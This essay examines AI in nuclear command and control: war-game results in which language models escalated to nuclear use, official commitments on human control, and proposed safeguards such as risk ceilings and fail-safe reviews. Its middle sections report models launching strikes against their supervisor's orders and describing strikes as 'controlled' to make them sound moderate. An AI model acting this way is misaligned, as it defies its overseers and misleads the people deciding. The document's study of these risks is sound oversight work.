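Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the scenarios they gave the models, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous than human leaders. In the 2023 war game on vulnerable command systems, 9 percent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the more serious crisis, but that game had different rules and far fewer turns, and its players, unlike leaders in a real crisis, knew that nobody would die.

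*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in simulations of four real crises. The models' choices were close to people's in the first round and diverged later. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, with little of the calculation about adversaries that filled Payne's transcripts. If the divergence holds for other scenarios, a short test against experts will overstate how closely a model's choices would match theirs several days into a crisis.

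Another problem is that the models had to choose from a fixed list of actions. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their crises with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it 19 percent of the time. Most of the models' alternatives combined listed actions or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The regular list also left out asking for more information and consulting allies, which a cautious adviser would often recommend first.

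### A model that decides

The briefing in Payne's first-strike scenario would not have met Eisenhower's rule for retaliation or Perimeter's conditions, because it contained only intelligence that an attack was coming. Gemini chose an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Other events in the game may have contributed, but nothing required the model to wait for a particular kind of evidence.

A fixed rule produces the same result whenever it is applied to the same facts, but a language model can produce different ones. A low rate of nuclear use would therefore not make a model safe if it had to decide repeatedly. If it chose nuclear use 1 percent of the time and made 50 independent decisions in a crisis, the chance that it would choose nuclear use at least once would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

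Officials could also argue over a fixed rule before anyone had to use it. Eisenhower deleted one example of an attack, a submarine in a harbor, because he saw that it was a bad one. A language model can't be edited this way, because its developers don't write down the conditions under which it would fire. A model might also disobey an order to stop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another set of simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

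The argument for letting a model use judgment is that fixed rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee. Until 1968, American orders called for a full attack on China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. A capable model might flag such an order as senseless, much as Petrov reasoned that a first strike was unlikely to involve only five missiles. But none of these studies, which measured how far models escalate, tested whether a model can identify a false alarm or a wrong target. A government could combine the two approaches by letting a model refuse to launch but never start a launch, though a mistaken refusal would weaken deterrence.

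### A model that advises

When a person makes the decision, the threats an AI adviser recommends are more worrying than its recommendations of nuclear use, which occur in less than 2 percent of cases. A leader could accept a threat as a moderate option, and in Payne's games threats usually led to more escalation. The advice can also vary without the user knowing, because a staff officer who asks once sees only one answer, with a confident explanation. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent some runs recommended a nuclear option and others did not.

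Asking a model the same question five times would expose this kind of inconsistency, but not a bias that all the runs share. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in a crisis and recommended nuclear use most often.

The reasons a model gives may also make an extreme step sound moderate. GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes before the deadline as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". People tend to accept a machine's output, and a president with only a few minutes to decide might remember those words better than the number of warheads. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly worry that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

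Analysts might instead ask a model to predict what an enemy will do. In Payne's games the forecasts were often good, but they failed when a deadline changed the opponent's behavior. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats hid a real strike, but its forecast was only a lesser nuclear threat. On that turn GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. A model could also overestimate the danger. If American analysts had a model play North Korea, the model's frequent nuclear threats might reflect what people have written about North Korea more than what Kim intends. The model's output could then repeat the analysts' own fears as if they were findings, as the KGB's VRYAN program did.

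The risk grows if a model also referees the game, because its wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Rivera's simulation used a language model as the referee, updating the state of the world after each day. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

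## 2024–2026: Rules and safeguards for machine authority to escalate

No government has announced that it would let a language model decide on nuclear use, and China, France, Britain and the United States have all promised to leave that decision to people. But a model can contribute to escalation long before that decision, and most existing promises and laws do not cover those earlier stages.

### What governments have promised

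| Commitment | How binding it is | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Political promise | Everything that comes before the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 US defense act | Enacted statement of policy, without a ban | How the president reaches a decision |
| Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense act | Not law as of mid-October 2026 | AI that selects nuclear targets |
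| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding within the Pentagon | A clear meaning for "appropriate" human judgment |
| US national security AI memorandum, June 5, 2026 | Binding on federal agencies, but outsiders cannot enforce it in court | Nuclear weapons, at least in the public text |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Recommendations | Any duty to comply |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Only reported | A text, and a definition of "major" military action |

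The 2024 statement followed a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) quotes its main commitment, "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States had submitted a similar paper in 2022. The commitment does not specify which human must have control, so Eisenhower's commanders would have satisfied it, as would the duty crew in Perimeter's bunker if they really could refuse to launch.

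Congress went a little further in the defense act for 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. These safeguards include checking messages from command authorities and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The section is titled "Sense of Congress", according to the summary in U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, and uses the verb "should", so it probably creates no duty that a court would enforce. It also protects how a decision is carried out more clearly than how it is made. A president could rely entirely on a model's advice, and the requirement for positive human actions would still be met if officers turned the keys.

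The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense authorization bill, finished on June 10, would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. That is a large gap, because the worst flaw in the American orders before 1968 concerned whom the missiles would hit. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress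 to include limits on military AI in the final act.

The main American rule for conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the original 2012 version neither required a human in the loop, as many people think the directive does, nor banned autonomous weapons. It made developers go through a demanding review by senior officials unless their weapon was exempt, as cyber weapons were. The 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Officials must ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could mean approving each shot or only deciding where to switch the weapon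 on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update its directive on autonomous weapons and requires it to review the directive every year after that. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the rules have changed. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, with the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". It also requires that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

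The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. That guidance had told agencies not to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. U.S. Strategic Command made the same promise in 2025, and other policies or a classified annex, also due by September 3, may preserve it. But the word "informing," which extended the rule to warning and advice, does not appear in the new public text.

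In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, with Russia and North Korea among those opposed. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. These resolutions reflect what most governments want, but they do not bind the nuclear-armed states.

The newest promise is the least clearly defined. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. He gave at least two versions of it, according to the Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans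 should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and another was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would forbid a ship's crew from leaving a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, while the second would allow that and possibly much more, depending on what counts as major. Bessent cited no text, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A binding agreement seems unlikely soon because the two leaders took opposite positions on international rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

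### What human approval leaves open

Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from the wider NC3 system, which also supplies warning and communications. Promises of human approval apply mostly to command and control, but AI is entering the wider system.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples of software that could help check missile warnings. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to weed out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. Such a program might have identified the faulty chip behind the 1980 false alarm well before officers sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

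These are good uses of AI, but they involve choices that no person approves. An officer can check and reject a false report of a missile, but if the software wrongly discards a real one, the officer has no report to check. Similarly, a president who receives three strike options ranked by a model has full authority over the choice, but may not think to ask why the list did not include waiting ten minutes.

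A September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, asks what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they cannot keep up without it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that tools that only make recommendations can cause unintended escalation while a human remains formally in control. Something like this almost happened with the Chinese ship in 2026.

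### How much AI to allow

Few people now argue publicly for letting AI launch nuclear weapons, so most of the disagreement is about analysis and advice.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, insists that humans must decide on nuclear use and choose the targets. But he thinks military planners should use AI to study how an enemy might react. In his invented example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. A model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. After a Chinese nuclear attack, a commander could similarly ask which reply would be most likely to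 end the war, and use the answer as one input among several.

Nobody could tell whether the 12 percent total for nuclear use was right. Even if the United States made ten such attacks and China never answered with nuclear weapons, that would prove little, because a true 12 percent risk would produce the same result about 28 percent of the time (0.88^10). Peters could fairly reply that human planners have no better data and also have to guess, and he recommends the models only on the condition that they predict better than people. But "10 percent" is easier to mistake for a measurement than a planner's guess usually is. It would be safer to use a model to find reactions the planners had overlooked, and to leave out the percentages.

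Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see both opportunities and risks in putting AI into the nuclear chain of command. They report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI a low priority for now. It continues some nuclear work, such as NC3 cybersecurity, but is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They call the 2024 statement a valuable first step that needs much more work. The low priority is somewhat reassuring about launch decisions but less so about advice, because officials at the start of a nuclear crisis would probably be using the same conventional planning and intelligence tools that the Pentagon is adopting fastest.

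Supporters of wider use of AI include people who run the nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said in 2024 that his command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize NC3. He expected AI to help combine nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data sharing with allies, but he also called for research into its cascading effects. Lowther and McGiffin went furthest, proposing automatic retaliation in 2019. Anyone who shares their worry that there is too little time to respond will find most of the safeguards below too slow, since nearly all of them add a check or remove an option.

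### A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan think promises about human control create a false sense of security. They want governments to agree on a maximum acceptable risk, such as a yearly chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million, and let each country decide how to stay under it.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. Early American rules told reactor builders which safety equipment to install. From 1975, researchers calculated how likely various chains of failures were, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target of less than one large release of radiation per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates the approach with a hypothetical skydiving rule, which would require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet whether the jumper pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

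For a command system, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that begins with one fault and branches at each safeguard. Saltini and Pan suggest starting with an AI system that produces false evidence of an attack. They give no figures, but suppose this happens once a year, automatic checks miss one in 100 of these errors, operators who check the original data miss one in 100 of the rest, and leaders order a launch in one in 100 of the cases that reach them. The yearly risk of a launch from this fault is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which is already ten times the proposed ceiling.

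That calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the errors that fool the automatic checks are realistic enough to fool operators half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000. Bracken worried about such connections between failures, which are also the hardest part of the calculation to estimate.

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the chance of an American or Russian launch on a false warning was 0.9 percent a year, or 90,000 times the ceiling. Even the bottom of their range was 2,000 times the ceiling. Their numbers are rough and could be far off, but a government would have to show that they were too high by a factor of thousands before adding any AI.

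It could not show from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million years without an accidental launch. It would have to calculate the risk from tests of the parts and assumptions about people, and Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organizational factors poorly.

Verification by another country would be harder still. Inspectors would need to know how warning data travels, how often officers check it and what a leader would probably do with it, all of which would help an attacker. Saltini and Pan argue that broad safety goals are more practical than rules about particular technologies, partly because such rules are hard to verify. A numerical ceiling would be hard to verify too. The United States and China could, however, compare their methods without revealing their results, and Saltini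 and Pan recommend that the two countries lead research on such methods.

The ceiling also covers only the "never" half of the always/never problem. A country could meet it with weapons that usually fail to launch when the president orders them to, so any serious version would also need a reliability threshold. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the calculation infeasible or the lowest achievable risk too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little the existing promises guarantee. That is probably the best argument for it. An event tree can show which safeguard matters most even if nobody trusts the final risk estimate.

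### Fail-safe reviews and tests before deployment

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear systems, intended to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe with current AI models.

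A review of this kind is less precise than a ceiling but easier to start, because a government can review its own system without an agreement with anyone else. It would need people with rare combinations of knowledge and security clearances. NTI observes that advanced AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team with both kinds of expert could therefore still miss a danger that only someone with both kinds of knowledge would notice.

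Reviewers also find only what they think to ask about, and officials can ignore the findings. The officials who reviewed the American delegation orders in 1964, for example, left the full attack on China in place.

Testing before deployment would catch some faults earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that five defense and nuclear agencies write a common procedure. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Strategic Command would then apply it, with stricter review for riskier uses. A model that predicts how warheads age could leak secrets but would not start a war, so it would need less scrutiny than one that interprets warning data.

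Testers would look for three main problems. They would measure how often a system invents information, using data similar to what it would handle in service, some of it highly secret. They would attack it with corrupted data and hidden instructions. They would also watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, since they may be less likely to question the machine then than in a quiet laboratory.

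The last test is the most useful for measuring automation bias. If operators caught all 300 false recommendations mixed in with good ones, testers could be about 95 percent confident that the operators would miss fewer than 1 in 100 under those conditions. But operators who know they are being tested will be more suspicious than usual, and no laboratory can reproduce a day when they expect a real attack.

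Another objection is that Strategic Command would help write the procedure, apply it and use the systems that passed, so it would partly be assessing its own work. A further problem is that a developer may update a model many times a year. Repeating the whole assessment after each update would conflict with the White House's demand for rapid adoption, but skipping it would leave operators with an untested system.

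### Genuine orders, containment and checks on the commander

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), written for the research group Forethought, covers automated forces in general. Human soldiers are a safeguard because they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is clearly unlawful. If machines replace them one level of command at a time, a bad order meets less and less resistance. In the extreme case, a hacker, a plotter inside the government or a faulty AI system could direct most of a country's forces by taking over a single point at the top of the command system.

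Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in a few hands, and Torges draws three groups of safeguards from their experience.

The first, integrity of command, means that forces act only on genuine orders. Each message carries a cryptographic code that identifies its sender, and engineers protect the equipment that creates and checks the codes. But damaged equipment or a lost key can block a legitimate order. Like the permissive action link, a code cannot show whether an order is sensible.

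Containment limits how much of a force any one control center can command. If ten separate centers each direct a tenth of a drone fleet, a hacker who captures one controls only that tenth. The centers must also differ from one another, because ten copies of the same software may share the flaw that let the hacker in. Military planners will object that dividing control makes coordination harder, when coordination was a large part of the reason for automating. Running several different systems also costs more, and systems from different companies may still make the same mistakes if the companies trained them on similar data.

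Soundness of command concerns orders from the top that are genuine but wrong. To guard against them, a force could require a second person to agree before it acts, or let lower units refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Either check could delay or block a justified response, and an enemy might create doubts to trigger a refusal. A second person also adds little protection if both people read the same AI summary.

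Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two groups, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which limits it. American nuclear practice fits this expectation, since codes and two-officer crews restrain everyone except the president.

### A grant of authority for defending a port

Suppose a commander wants an automated battery to defend a port against cruise missiles, which may leave the crew less than a minute to react. A written grant of authority could begin with five clauses. The system, dates and numbers are hypothetical.

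1. **Trigger.** The battery may fire without approval at a missile that is on course to hit the port within 60 seconds.
2. **Evidence.** A radar and an infrared camera must both track the object, and each must send its data directly to the battery. Neither a broken sensor nor lost contact with headquarters counts as evidence of an attack.
3. **Permitted response.** The battery may fire two interceptors at each missile and eight in total. It may not fire at the ship, aircraft or launcher that the missile came from, or at anything over foreign territory.
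4. **Expiry.** The authority begins at noon on January 1, 2027, and ends at noon on January 31, or earlier if the commander withdraws it. After that, a person must order each shot.
5. **Review.** By noon on January 21, the commander must confirm in writing which enemy missiles the battery should expect, which friendly and civilian aircraft use the area, and whether the port still needs automatic defense. Otherwise the authority ends then.

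The third clause prevents the battery's use from gradually extending to retaliation, the danger James Lay noticed in the 1958 instructions. The fifth clause concerns the kinds of missile because nobody had narrowed the Patriot software's broad criteria before it misidentified a British bomber as a missile.

Each proposed safeguard would add something:

| Safeguard | Added clause |
|---|---|
| Numerical ceiling | An attached estimate must put the chance of firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft during the 30 days below 1 in 1,000. |
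| Fail-safe review | A team from outside the command examines the battery and its records by January 21, and may suspend the authority. |
| Risk assessment before deployment | Only the software version tested with this crew may hold the authority. An update ends it until the crew passes a new test. |
| Genuine orders only | The battery accepts a change or extension only in a message with a valid code from the commander's headquarters. |
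| Limits on what one compromised point can reach | The battery cannot send firing orders to other batteries, and its neighbor runs different classification software. |
| Checks on orders from the top | Two officers must approve any response beyond clause 3, and one of them must first examine the sensor data himself. |

If 200 friendly or civilian flights a day pass within range, the battery will observe 6,000 during the month, so the ceiling allows a dangerous mistake on only about 1 flight in 6 million. Two independent sensors could meet this limit. If each mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights, both will do so on the same flight once in 100 million, and the risk for the month is about 1 in 17,000. But if a single program interprets both sensors and itself mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights, the risk for the month is about 45 percent. The evidence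 clause should therefore also require a separate program for each sensor.

Even with every clause in the table, the grant would not address the accident that killed Lieutenant White in 2003, when an officer ordered launchers to be made ready without realizing that the battery would then fire by itself. A reviewer who knew about that case could add a rule that any order to ready the launchers switches the battery to manual mode. The Senate committee's draft would help reviewers learn of such cases by creating a central record of failures and near misses and requiring systems to keep the data and logic used to select targets.

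The safeguards would also make the port somewhat less protected. In heavy fog the infrared camera might not detect a real missile, and the crew would have less than a minute to decide whether to fire on radar alone. If an attack cut the link to headquarters on January 30, the authority would expire the next day, during the fighting, because no coded extension could get through.

The commander could let two officers at the battery extend the authority for 24 hours if they had seen missiles hit the port. That seems a reasonable risk for a weapon that can destroy only what is already flying toward the port. The same rule would be much harder to justify for a system that could strike back at another country, because lost contact would prolong the machine's authority just when leaders could no longer stop it.
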